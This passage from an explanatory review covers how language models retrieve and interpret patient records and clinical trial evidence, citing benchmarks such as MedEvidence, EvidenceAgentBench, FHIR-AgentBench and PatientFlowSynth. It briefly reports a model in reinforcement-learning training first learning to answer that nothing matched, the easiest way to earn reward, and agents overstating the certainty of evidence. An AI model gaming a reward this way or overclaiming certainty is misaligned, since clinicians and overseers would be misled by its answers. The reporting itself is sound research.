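A failed search of a patient's record can be hard to notice. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that omissions will hold back clinical tools more than hallucinations, which are claims that the patient's data do not support. A clinician can check a suspicious claim by following its link to the source note, but an omitted fact has no link. If a summary of the metformin patient's record leaves out the note about her stopping the drug, it will still look complete. To discover the omission, the doctor would have to read the whole record, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

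Their second argument is that search is improving more slowly than language models. They point to a 2020 competition for searching COVID-19 research. A basic system from the 1960s won the first round, although modern methods were clearly ahead by the third. Hallucinations should therefore become rarer while omissions persist. Clinicians may be unprepared for this. The lead author had interviewed eight, who all raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until he asked.

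Roberts and colleagues say they know of no large study of the harm from omissions. They also note that an omission can occur because the search misses the fact or because the model receives the fact and leaves it out. Longer contexts should reduce omissions of the first kind, though patient records are growing too.

In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, using the records of 68 Stanford patients. In a sample of the answers, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record. But even the most complete answers, from Claude Opus 4.7, included only 78% of the facts in the reference answers. Roberts and colleagues appear to be right that omission is the bigger problem, at least for this kind of question.

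The strongest reply to them is that much of this omission happens after retrieval. Claude achieved its 78% without any search, because the system filled its context with the patient's most recent notes. For 445 of the 508 questions, all the supporting facts were in the last 180,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which fit into the context of every model tested. Even if Claude had found nothing for the other 63 questions (12% of the total), that would explain only 12 of the 22 missing points. The other 10 or more must come from facts that were in the model's context.

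Some of those omissions may be reasonable, because clinicians differ over what belongs in an answer. Cahoon and colleagues found that comparing a model with a single reference answer understates its performance. Still, better search did not solve the problem. Retrieving passages by similarity of meaning matched or beat the long context while using 69% fewer tokens, but it also left out many facts. Letting the model run its own searches was no better, and for Claude it was 8 points worse than supplying the recent notes.

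Comparing omissions with hallucinations also leaves out misinterpretation, such as confusing the rules for starting metformin with those for continuing it. Hallucinations can also be dangerous even when they are rare. Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity, cites research that found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in clinical notes written by language models. Of the hallucinated sentences, 44% could have affected diagnosis or management.

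### Why the balance shifts

The German questions mostly asked what a guideline recommends, and harder tasks leave more room for reasoning errors. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged whether a clinical trial's design could have biased its results. Even when a model quoted nearly the same evidence as the experts, it reached a different judgment in 18.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 40.1% of cases. Some of these disagreements may be differences of opinion, but the models had clearly found the right sentences.

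A stronger model's effect on this balance is harder to predict. It makes fewer reasoning errors, but it has also learned more in training, so it can often answer correctly after a failed search, and the failure isn't counted as an error. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a 2026 test on a German guideline for oral surgery, adding retrieval mainly helped the weaker models. The gains for the strong ones were small or not statistically significant. A strong model benefits most from search when the question concerns something it could not have learned in training, such as a new trial or a patient's latest eGFR.

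Improvements in search also change the shares by simple arithmetic. If *R* is the number of retrieval errors, *G* the number of reasoning errors and *P* the number due to phrasing, the share due to reasoning is *G* / (*R* + *G* + *P*). The first row below contains the counts from Vach and colleagues. The others show what would happen if better search removed some of the retrieval errors and changed nothing else:

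| Retrieval errors | Reasoning errors | Phrasing errors | Share due to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 16% |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 27% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 40% |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% |

The model makes the same eight reasoning errors in every row. In practice the number would probably rise, because some retrieval errors would become reasoning errors. In the invented example from the first section, raising *s* from 0.70 to 0.90 without changing *a* increases the share of errors due to reasoning from 37% to 69%, even though overall accuracy improves.

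## Can models weigh several studies at once?

In most of the tests so far, a single passage contained the answer. But doctors often face questions that several trials have studied, in different patients and with different results. A model can read each trial correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together.

Cochrane, an international non-profit organization, publishes systematic reviews, in which people weigh the studies by hand. The reviewers search for every relevant study, judge whether flaws in each one could have biased its result, and pool the results where they can. They then state how confident readers should be in the pooled result. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* that a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, which explains the interest in having language models do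 some of the work.

### From separate trials to one conclusion

A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines, which Polzak and colleagues reproduce in part, shows how pooling works. Two trials with 168,540 participants compared two doses of the vaccine Shanchol with placebo over two years. In one trial the risk ratio was 0.24, meaning that vaccinated people had about a quarter of the risk of cholera. In the other it was 0.55. The reviewers gave each trial a weight:

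*w* = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

SE, the standard error of the trial's result on a logarithmic scale, is smaller for more precise trials. τ² measures how much the true effect varies between trials. With standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15 and a τ² of 0.33, the weights are 2.92 and 2.84, so the two trials count almost equally. The pooled risk ratio is 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.81.

If the reviewers had ignored the disagreement between the studies and set τ² to zero, they would have calculated a risk ratio of 0.32 with an interval from 0.27 to 0.38. The two averages are close, but the narrower interval makes the size of the benefit look much more certain than it is.

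Cochrane reviewers use GRADE to rate their certainty in a result as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as risk of bias, disagreement between studies, patients or outcomes that don't quite fit the question, and wide confidence intervals. They rated the two-year result for Shanchol as moderate. Neither trial report contains the pooled result or the rating, so a model that receives only the trial reports has to work out both.

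### Matching the reviewers' conclusions

In May 2025, Polzak and colleagues released MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, and used it to test whether models can weigh several studies at once. Each question asks how one treatment compares with another on a particular outcome. The model receives the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion and chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analyzed the data but could not draw a conclusion. "Insufficient data" means that the studies lacked the data needed for an analysis.

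DeepSeek V3 scored highest of the 24 models, at 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly. The best score is about 30 points below GPT-4o-mini's score when Wang and Chen gave it the abstract of the Cochrane review itself. The questions and models differ, but the gap suggests that repeating a reviewer's conclusion is much easier than reaching it from the trials.

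The models tested in MedEvidence all date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The pattern of errors is more useful, although some explanations for it are weaker than they appear.

Accuracy fell as the combined length of the papers grew, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Among models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, the drop was mainly due to medical models with short context limits, which had to read long papers in pieces. The weakest models usually scored higher with abstracts than with full papers, by as much as 24.8 points, but DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 points higher with full papers.

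The number of papers made no clear difference to accuracy, and no model reached 60% even on questions with a single source. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in judging individual studies rather than in combining them.

One such question was whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue more than placebo. The only source was a trial in people with Parkinson's disease, whose abstract reports a significant improvement with the drug and a smaller, non-significant one with placebo. DeepSeek V3 answered that the drug lowered fatigue, and no model chose the reviewers' answer of "no difference". A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not establish that the groups differ, which is why the reviewers compared them directly. The evidence was arguably not sufficient for the models to reach the same answer. They could have treated the benefit as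 uncertain, but they could not have repeated the reviewers' comparison because the abstract gives no figures for the placebo group.

That problem may affect other questions too. For 215 of the 329 papers, the models received only the abstract, and reviewers often find the reasons to distrust a trial in its full text.

In another case, the full text was available. The question compared daily testing with 10 days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with someone who had COVID-19. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many schools lacked test data for staff and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem. It also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question covered all infections. This was a clear reasoning error. All 24 models got the question wrong.

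Models matched the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack skepticism toward weak studies. The models also did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. That answer is mostly correct when the evidence is low-certainty, so the two findings probably reflect the same weakness.

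The answer key somewhat exaggerates this weakness. Models often confused "no difference" with "uncertain effect", but the key doesn't clearly separate the two either. It counts "no significant difference" in a review as "no difference", even though a non-significant result may only mean that the trials were too small to detect a difference.

Agreement between sources seemed to matter even more. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when every source, taken alone, supported the reviewers' conclusion and 41% when none did. However, Polzak and colleagues also used DeepSeek V3 to judge which conclusion each source supported. When a question had only one source, the model had in effect already answered it from the same paper, so a large gap was almost inevitable.

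Medical fine-tuning (further training on medical text) did not improve accuracy in any comparison and usually lowered it. Some of this was a formatting problem. The four medical models gave valid answers to fewer than 60% of the questions, and OpenBioLLM 8B gave no valid answers. The scoring program was so strict that it rejected a correct answer from DeepSeek V3 for being in bold.

*HealthContradict* (2026) reports more favorable results for medical models than *MedEvidence*. It tested models on 920 health questions, each with two documents that took opposite positions, and found that fine-tuned biomedical models were good at using correct documents and resisting incorrect ones. This may be because each *HealthContradict* question has a known factual answer, so a model with more medical knowledge can dismiss the wrong document, whereas *MedEvidence* often requires the model to doubt a study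 whose result sounds plausible.

Polzak and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the models to be more careful by summarizing each study's design and population and grading its evidence before answering. It helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%, and models still did worse on low-certainty evidence.

Newer models may be better at judging individual papers. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared models, including GPT-5, with specialists who assessed research on microbes and cancer. Hallucinations were rare and came mostly from smaller models. But in two instances, GPT-5 did not accept that a paper met a criterion when every expert thought it did. The models were also given explicit criteria. Huang and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since they found that models disagreed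 with experts about trial bias.

### When studies disagree

Two trials can contradict each other and both be right. In *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale*, Lan, Menke and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 542 pairs of contradictory claims about a drug, starting from 224,756 abstracts of randomized trials. The trials measured different outcomes in 64.0% of the pairs, studied different populations in 51.3%, and used different doses or durations in 35.6%. About three-quarters of the pairs had more than one such difference.

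A good synthesis has to find where studies disagree and explain why. The system that Lan and colleagues built around a language model was better at detecting contradictions (F₁ = 0.744) than at identifying their causes (F₁ = 0.482). The F₁ score combines precision and recall, and a perfect system scores 1.

Recent general-purpose models can at least detect a clear conflict in the evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 evidence that vitamin D with calcium reduces falls in older adults, then added a trial in which a large annual dose of vitamin D increased falls. In all five runs, the model answered that the evidence was mixed. It also detected the conflict every time in two similar cases about blood sugar control. These conflicts were between two or three short passages, which makes them easier to detect than a conflict among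 many papers.

In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much contradictory evidence harms a model's answers. They had five small or older models use PubMed abstracts to answer questions about medicines, and compared the answers with official Australian patient leaflets. They report that word overlap with the leaflets fell by 18.2% on average when the retrieved abstracts contradicted each other, but the scores in their results table give a fall of only about 12%.

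Contradiction explains only part of that fall. Overlap was also about 9% lower with the abstracts that contradicted each other least than with those that best matched the question, so most of the loss probably came from less relevant abstracts. Lower overlap also does not necessarily mean a less accurate answer, because a model can give the right advice in different words. *Behind the Magic*, an essay on the website Sensible Medicine, nevertheless cites the study as evidence that accuracy drops by up to 20%.

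The essay's own example, the treatment of stable angina, is more persuasive. Doctors long treated this condition, chest pain from narrowed heart arteries, by opening the artery with a stent. The COURAGE trial gave evidence against this practice, and the later ISCHEMIA trial added more. In the years just after COURAGE, a search for evidence on stable angina would have found more papers for stents than against them, so a system that followed the majority would have recommended the old treatment. Conflicts within one patient's record are a different problem, because the question is usually which entry is true of the patient now.

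### Counting trials rather than papers

A large trial often produces several papers, such as a main report followed by analyses of subgroups, side effects or longer follow-up. The Cochrane Handbook, a manual for systematic reviews, tells reviewers to link all reports of the same trial. A later paper can add useful detail, but it does not repeat the experiment in new patients.

When two separate trials agree and each has a standard error of σ, pooling them gives a standard error of σ/√2, or about 0.71σ, which makes the confidence interval 29% narrower. If two papers describe the same result in the same patients, the standard error should stay at σ. A model that treats them as two trials overstates the precision of the evidence, because the second paper adds no patients.

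Krishna and colleagues tested whether models make this mistake. One of their cases uses the claim that erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine, reduces how often adults with episodic migraine have attacks. The model starts with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The two candidates for the next piece of evidence are a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial.

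In the first task, GPT-5.5 received both candidate papers and had to choose the one that added independent evidence. It chose ARISE in all ten runs, five with each order of the papers. In the second task, the model received the STRIVE report and one added paper, and had to assess the overall evidence for the claim. When the added paper was the later STRIVE analysis, GPT-5.5 marked it as independent support in all five runs.

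The same thing happened with a drug for asthma and another for kidney disease. GPT-5.5 correctly treated an exact copy of the earlier evidence as adding nothing new, but it did not treat a new paper on an old trial the same way.

The two tasks differed in their instructions as well as their format. Only the prompt for choosing between the papers explained that a later analysis of the same trial is not independent. Without that definition, GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent" to mean a separate publication when it assessed the evidence. A follow-up test on the kidney drug supports this explanation, because the model stopped making the error once the prompt stated that reports from the same trial add detail but not independent support. A doctor who asks what the evidence shows is unlikely to include that rule, so the error could still matter in practice.

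Krishna and colleagues also tested an instruction to group papers by trial before judging the evidence. They used two new cases, one about HIV treatment and one about lung cancer drugs. On each case, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in four of five runs without the instruction and in none with it. With the instruction, it still counted the separate trial as independent support in every run. The instruction also worked for Ministral-3-8B on the lung cancer case, but two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, made the mistake every time with or without it. The researchers did not try the instruction on the erenumab case.

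Only five of the experiment's 14 clinical cases test this error on its own. Repeating a case shows whether the model's answer is stable, but does not add new cases. GPT-5.5 made the mistake at least once in all five, but the cases were not a random sample, because the researchers picked them to isolate the problem. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with the model making the mistake in only about half of similar cases. The study also measured whether the model labeled a paper as independent, so it does not show how often the mistake would change a treatment recommendation.

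### Stating how certain the evidence is

Even a correct conclusion can mislead if it sounds more certain than the evidence allows. *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era* makes the related argument that an answer is not automatically as authoritative as the evidence behind it.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested how well models convey certainty, using 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The models worked as agents, running their own literature searches before answering. Answers earned points for the direction and size of the effect, the GRADE rating, suitable wording, sources and harms, and lost points for faults such as invented citations. A perfect answer scored 1, and Gumus counted anything below 0.6 as a failure.

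In one condition the agents could find the Cochrane review. In the other, the tools hid it along with all other Cochrane reviews, and returned only papers from before the date of the reviewers' own search:

| | Review available | Review hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 65 | 40 |
| Runs per question for each model | 3 | 1 |
| Range of the four models' mean scores | 0.839–0.895 | 0.320–0.570 |
| Runs that ended without an answer | 11 of 780 | 43 of 160 |

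The high scores mostly reflect agents finding and reporting a synthesis that somebody else had already done. When the review was available, agents that read it failed in 2.3% of their answers, compared with 29.8% for agents that never retrieved it. All 15 failures among agents that had read the review involved citation penalties, and all 15 answers would have passed without them. The agents were not assigned to read or skip the review, so harder questions could explain part of the gap. Even so, on questions where only some runs read the review, those runs scored 0.317 higher than the others.

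In one failed run, the agent found a 2020 Cochrane review with a note in its record that newer reviews now covered the question. The agent did not look for them and reported low certainty. The current review has high-certainty evidence that the treatment makes no difference.

The low scores with the review hidden are harder to interpret because, unlike MedEvidence, this test measures search and synthesis together. Many agents kept searching until they reached a limit of 40 messages. When Gumus doubled the limit for three of the models on 24 questions, two improved by about 0.29 points and the third by 0.07. All three still scored well below their results with the review available. But nobody checked whether the agents had found enough trials to reach the reviewers' conclusion, so many of these failures may be retrieval errors.

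The results on wording are more relevant to reasoning errors. Under the scoring rules, an answer should state high-certainty findings plainly, use "probably" or "likely" for moderate certainty and "may" or "might" for low certainty, and call very-low-certainty findings very uncertain. When the review was available, models lost the point for wording more often than any other, each in 19% to 33% of runs. The rate was highest for low-certainty evidence, at 48% of runs. In most cases, the agent gave an acceptable GRADE rating but described the effect in words that did not match it.

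Of the 639 answers from agents that had read the review, 114 (18%) stated the finding with too much certainty. Overstatement accounted for 78% of the answers that lost the point for wording when the review was available. It has little effect on the overall score because wording is worth only one point out of 10 to 12, so an answer with no other fault would still score at least 0.90.

Some of these answers may not deserve the penalty. Across both conditions, nearly half of the answers marked as too strong stated plainly that a treatment made little or no difference. Gumus lets physicians decide whether such statements overstate low-certainty evidence. If physicians accept the wording, the 18% could fall considerably.

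When the Cochrane review was hidden, the agents more often understated the certainty of the evidence than overclaimed. In a sample of 17 failed answers, 10 gave a lower certainty than the review and only 2 overclaimed. The caution was often reasonable, since the agents had found less evidence than the reviewers.

All four models were open-weight and ran on a laptop, so the results do not describe the leading commercial systems of late 2026. Physicians have not yet validated the scoring. Gumus drafted the scoring rules from the reviews' abstracts, and another local model did most of the grading. A second LLM judge agreed with the first on 94% of decisions when the review was available and found almost the same rate of unsuitable wording, but two models can make the same mistakes.

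One answer suggests that the grading may be too lenient. The agent began by saying that the evidence was high-certainty and that the treatment made little or no difference, although the Cochrane review found the effect very uncertain. Later in the answer, the agent described the certainty as low to very low. The judge accepted the later statement, and the answer passed with a score of 0.75.

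## Can models interpret coded patient records once they have retrieved them?

Trial reports are prose, but much of a patient's record is structured data, whose meaning depends on codes, links and status fields. A model can retrieve the right entries and still misread them. Models often do this when given only the raw data, and less often when they can run code or are given the rules for the status fields.

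### How FHIR stores a record

Many health systems now exchange records in a standard format called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). It divides a record into typed items, each with its own ID and fields, and the items link to one another. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, therefore describe a patient's record as a graph. To answer a clinical question, software often has to follow links through several items. The record of the woman in the metformin example might include these:

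| Item type | Contents |
|---|---|
| Observation | An eGFR of 38, its date, and the status "final" |
| MedicationRequest | An order with the status "active" and a link to a Medication item |
| Medication | The drug's name, metformin |
| Encounter | The visit at which the doctor wrote the order, with the status "finished" |

A metformin order may not contain the word "metformin", and it does not prove that the patient took the drug. A MedicationRequest records only that someone asked for a drug. The pharmacy may never have supplied it, a nurse may have withheld the dose, or the patient may have stopped taking it at home. Hospitals can record each dose a nurse gives in a separate type of item, a MedicationAdministration, so finding out what a patient received requires a different search from finding out what a doctor ordered.

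Status fields can be misread in other ways. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test result marked "entered-in-error" is not a negative result. The wording also differs between item types. A vaccination that took place has the status "completed", but a visit that is over has the status "finished", and "completed" is not a valid status for a visit.

FHIR also lets hospitals choose their own codes and leave optional fields empty. In one test, an agent searched for a patient's breathing rate under the international code, 9279-1. The hospital had used its own code, 220210, so the agent reported that no such measurement existed.

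### Retrieving the items and answering correctly

That case comes from *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, September 2025), a benchmark of 2,931 questions about individual patients, adapted from questions that hospital staff contributed to an earlier project. The answers come from real, de-identified records in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. An average record has about 9,000 items and takes up about 3 million tokens, so an agent has to select what to fetch. Four-fifths of the questions need at most two items. For about 24%, the correct answer is that the record contains nothing that matches.

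The researchers gave the model o4-mini several sets of tools. The main search tool fetched every item of a chosen type for the patient, such as all Observations. Some agents could search only once, while others could search repeatedly, and some could also write and run Python code on what they had fetched:

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 41% | 58% | 22% |
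| One search, with code | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Repeated searches | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Repeated searches, with code | 35% | 68% | 50% |

Repeated searching alone raised recall to 71%, but only 20% of the answers were correct. With code, the agent retrieved slightly less but got 50% of the answers right. Lee, Bach and colleagues conclude that models struggle to interpret FHIR's nested structure without code.

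The volume of data probably also explains much of the gap. At 3 million tokens for 9,000 items, an average item takes about 330 tokens. The researchers limited every model to 32,000 tokens, enough for fewer than 100 items. An agent that fetched a patient's thousands of Observations scored well on recall but could not have read most of them. On questions about Observations, the agent with repeated searches retrieved 61% of the needed items but answered under 1% of the questions correctly. Code raised the share of correct answers to 37%, since a program can filter a long list without the model reading it.

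Code reduced accuracy when lists were short, from 89% to 79% on questions about visits and from 92% to 81% on questions about procedures. About half of the overall benefit of code came from questions with nothing to find, where the agent's accuracy rose from 9% to 74%. Some of those answers may have been correct by luck, because a program that searches in the wrong place also finds nothing.

To separate interpretation from retrieval, the researchers also looked at just the questions with perfect recall, where the agent had fetched every item it needed. Agents answered these questions more accurately when they had fetched fewer irrelevant items, but accuracy was far from 100% even at the highest precision. This is reasonable evidence that some errors remain after successful retrieval, but weaker evidence that irrelevant items cause errors. Because the tool fetches every item of a type, low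 precision mostly means that the patient has a long list of such items, and questions about long lists may be harder for other reasons. The group also includes questions with nothing to find, which count as having perfect recall and precision.

### The missing famotidine

One question was how many times a patient had been prescribed famotidine, which reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital visit. The correct answer was one. The agent fetched the patient's 4 visits and 77 medication orders and wrote a program to count how many orders from the last visit named famotidine.

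In FHIR, an order can either contain the drug's name in a field called medicationCodeableConcept or link to a separate Medication item through a field called medicationReference. All 77 orders used the link. The agent's program checked only medicationCodeableConcept and found no match, so the agent answered zero.

Lee, Bach and colleagues class this as an error of interpretation. By the stricter definition in the first section, it is a retrieval error, because the agent never fetched the item with the drug's name. But a better search engine would not have helped, because the agent already had the link and had to recognize that it should follow it. Such failures seem to be common, since even the best agent retrieved only 20% of the items needed for medication questions and answered 14% of those questions correctly.

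Two other cases are clearly reasoning errors. In one, the agent was asked how often a patient had come to the hospital in the past year. It counted an outpatient appointment as a hospital visit and answered two instead of one. In the other, it was asked for the number of hemoglobin tests and answered three instead of two because it counted every result with "hemoglobin" in its name, including one with a different code.

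More capable models can also omit a code they have retrieved. In a run described in *PhysicianBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved a diagnosis code for adrenal insufficiency but left it out of its output. It then misclassified the patient's secondary adrenal insufficiency, which starts outside the adrenal glands, as primary.

### Newer results on the same questions

In May 2026, Knorr and colleagues reported results on 424 of the FHIR-AgentBench questions. o4-mini scored 47%, close to its original result, Gemini 3 Flash scored 52%, and GLM-5, a large open-weight model, scored 59%. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 20%, but reinforcement learning on such questions, with a reward for each correct answer, raised its score to 77%.

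During this training, the model first learned to answer that nothing matched, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. Its answers to questions that required the data improved only later. Most of its remaining failures involved links between items, including the link from an order to the drug's name.

The researchers conclude that small models lacked specialized training rather than ability. The large gain supports this conclusion, but they trained and tested the model on the same server, with records from the same 100 patients. The model may have learned how one hospital fills in its fields, which would be less useful at other hospitals.

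Whether written instructions help also depends on local detail. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) had gpt-oss-120b write short instructions for itself based on its past failures, and kept only those that improved its results on other questions. On FHIR-AgentBench, this raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.2%. Instructions learned on other benchmarks lowered it to between 45.7% and 48.3%, even when those benchmarks also used FHIR.

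*FHIRPath-QA* (2026), a similar benchmark, found that no standard model scored above 42%, though it tested only small or older models such as o4-mini. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) reports lower scores on FHIR-AgentBench questions, such as 133 out of 500 for GPT-OSS, but it deliberately gave the models faulty search tools. None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Which table tasks are hard?

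A simpler test removes retrieval altogether by placing a small table in the prompt. Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025), in *EHRStruct*, tested 20 models on 11 such tasks, using both synthetic patients and real intensive-care records. Gemini 2.5 had the best results overall:

| Task | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Find patients with a value above a limit | 98% | 95% |
| Find patients with a value below a limit | 58% | 84% |
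| Count entries | 92% | 95% |
| Average several values | 82% | 47% |
| Add up several values | 83% | 36% |
| Subtract one value from another | 100% | 97% |

The weakness with values below a limit matters for clinical rules such as the metformin label, which depends on whether the eGFR is below 30 or 45. Having the model write code largely fixes this kind of error. The researchers built EHRMaster, a system in which the model plans its steps, matches them to the table's columns, and writes a program if the task needs one. With EHRMaster, Gemini 2.5 scored 100% on both tasks with limits and at least 95% on counting, averaging and adding.

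Models did much worse at recognizing a diagnosis from its code. For example, a model might see 44054006, the SNOMED CT code for type 2 diabetes, and have to say whether the patient had diabetes. The best score on the synthetic data was 55%, where guessing would give 50%. EHRMaster raised Gemini 1.5's score to 89% but Gemini 2.5's only to 60%. Running a program cannot supply the meaning of a diagnosis code that the model does not recognize. A hospital can avoid much of this problem by including the written description with each code.

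The models also scored close to chance at predicting deaths and choosing treatments, but the evidence may have been insufficient for these tasks. In one sample question, the model is given a table with a patient's temperature, body mass index, smoking status and a few similar facts, and has to judge whether the patient is likely to die during the simulation, which a doctor could not do reliably from those facts either.

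In the published results, each of the four Qwen models has the same score on the synthetic and real data in all 11 tasks, almost certainly because of a copying mistake. The Gemini and GPT scores differ between the two datasets.

Real databases are harder because the agent must also find the right tables and codes. In *EHR-Complex*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models query a database of 365,000 patients using Python and the database language SQL. One of the two best models, Kimi-K2.5, averaged 85% on questions about one patient but only 40% on questions about groups of patients. The most common failures were faulty query logic, wrong medical codes and misunderstandings of the question. The single-patient score is more relevant to a doctor seeing a patient, but the models were also inconsistent. When given each question four times, nearly every model got all four answers right on fewer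 than half of the questions.

### When the chart does not settle the question

FHIR-AgentBench gives credit for answering "none" whether or not the agent looked in the right place. PatientFlowSynth tests this more carefully by using matched charts, which keep the patient and the question the same but change the evidence. If the question is whether a patient received a vaccine at a particular visit, the four versions are:

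| Vaccination items in the chart | Correct label |
|---|---|
| One marked "completed" | Supported |
| One marked "not-done" | Refuted |
| None that settles the question | Insufficient evidence |
| One "completed" and one "not-done" | Conflicting evidence |

The full benchmark has 18,000 tasks based on 225 synthetic patients. An agent achieves what Cuturrufo and colleagues call strict success only if it gives the correct labels, cites exactly the items that justify them, and completes every required search.

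In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna attempted two versions of each of 3,600 tasks. One version asked about the patient's latest "completed" visit, and the other added a hint that FHIR gives such visits the status "finished". The hint raised strict success from 40.7% to 51.3%, and the share of tasks with fully correct labels from 61.5% to 73.0%. The strict scores are lower partly because the scoring rejected some searches equivalent to the required one.

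On the 900 tasks where the evidence was insufficient, however, the hint made the labels worse. The share that Luna labeled correctly fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. The published counts show where the loss occurred:

| Insufficient-evidence tasks | Number | Correct without hint | Correct with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna found the visit both times | 661 | 208 (31%) | 199 (30%) |
| Luna found the visit only with the hint | 239 | 235 (98%) | 65 (27%) |
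| All | 900 | 443 (49%) | 264 (29%) |

Without the hint, Luna failed to find the visit in 239 tasks but gave the correct label in 235 of them. "Insufficient evidence" was the natural answer without the visit, and it happened to be correct. Once the hint led Luna to the visit, it usually gave a wrong label, about as often as it did in the other 661 tasks, so the failed retrievals had been masking errors of interpretation.

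This is the most plausible explanation, but the analysis of Luna's searches does not prove it. The researchers did not randomly assign Luna to find or miss a visit, and the charts where it needed help may differ from the others. The hint may have affected how Luna judged the evidence as well as how it searched. Even after finding the same visit, Luna could retrieve different items. Because Luna attempted each version of a task only once, some labels would have changed by chance. The researchers planned this analysis only after seeing the main results.

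The pattern recurred in 48 new patients. With the hint, strict success rose from 37.8% to 48.9% for Luna and from 35.9% to 80.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while correct "insufficient evidence" labels fell for both. Other models gained little. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 64.1% to 65.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 18.2% to 14.6%, and both changes could be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B found the visit in over 99% of tasks without the hint, yet its strict success was only about 9%.

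### Supplying the status rules

Cuturrufo and colleagues tested whether models do better when told what status fields mean, using edited versions of 74 real patients' records from MIMIC-IV. Every prompt explained which searches and citations the scoring required, and half also gave the complete rules for which statuses support or refute a claim. The rules raised the strict success rate from 62.7% to 97.1% for Luna and from 62.5% to 99.2% for Terra.

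The improvement was greatest when evidence was insufficient. Adding the rules raised the number of such cases labeled correctly from 1 of 148 to all 148 for Luna, and from none to all 148 for Terra. Random errors would have left more cases correct by chance, so the near-zero scores without the rules suggest that the models were consistently applying a different rule from the benchmark's.

Some of these rules are matters of convention. For example, the benchmark treats a canceled test as refuting the claim that a result exists, though someone could reasonably call that insufficient evidence. Cuturrufo and colleagues describe the rules as policies for the benchmark, not universal clinical definitions. One clinical reviewer agreed with the benchmark's labels in 22 of 24 selected cases and another agreed in all 24, but they too had received definitions and examples beforehand. The low scores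 without rules may therefore overstate how badly the models misunderstand records. The high scores with rules are still useful to a hospital, which can put its own conventions in the prompt.

The rules need to be complete. In another experiment, a short note told the models which statuses indicate a usable test result but omitted that the result must also have a value. With this note, Luna wrongly labeled 15 of 32 cases with insufficient evidence as "supported", compared with 3 when it was given an irrelevant note of the same length.

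These experiments cannot show how often models misread real charts. The researchers made all four evidence states equally common, which is unlikely in a clinic, and software wrote the questions in a fixed style. The real records came from a single hospital database, and the researchers edited them to create the four states. The scoring does not accept a free-text note in place of a coded result, so the tests do not cover notes that contradict the coded data.

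Written rules help less when the calculation is long. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 could calculate research measures from intensive-care databases, such as the SOFA score for organ failure. Detailed instructions raised the average share of matching values by 13.6 percentage points. In a subset of eight tasks, a plain statement of the clinical rules produced most of the gain, so the content mattered more than the format. But only 25 of 280 runs with instructions passed every check, compared with 13 of 280 without them. The checks were demanding, since some outputs had millions of rows.

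A model that follows the rules exactly can also reproduce their flaws. The benchmark's reference SOFA calculation gives an organ zero points, the score for normal function, when a measurement is missing, so a model that follows it perfectly will count an untested organ as healthy.

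## What happens when tables and clinical notes disagree?

A model that reads coded data perfectly can still answer wrongly, because the data may be out of date or mistaken. Clinical notes often contain the correction, but they also contain errors. The main recent test measures whether a model can detect disagreements between the two. Working out which is true of the patient is harder, and depends on how and when someone made each entry.

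### Why the records diverge

Some differences are mistakes. *EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes overworked clinicians importing the wrong medication list, pasting in outdated text or entering test results incorrectly. Other differences come from timing. A nurse may record a dose immediately while the doctor writes the note hours later, and a discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay in retrospect.

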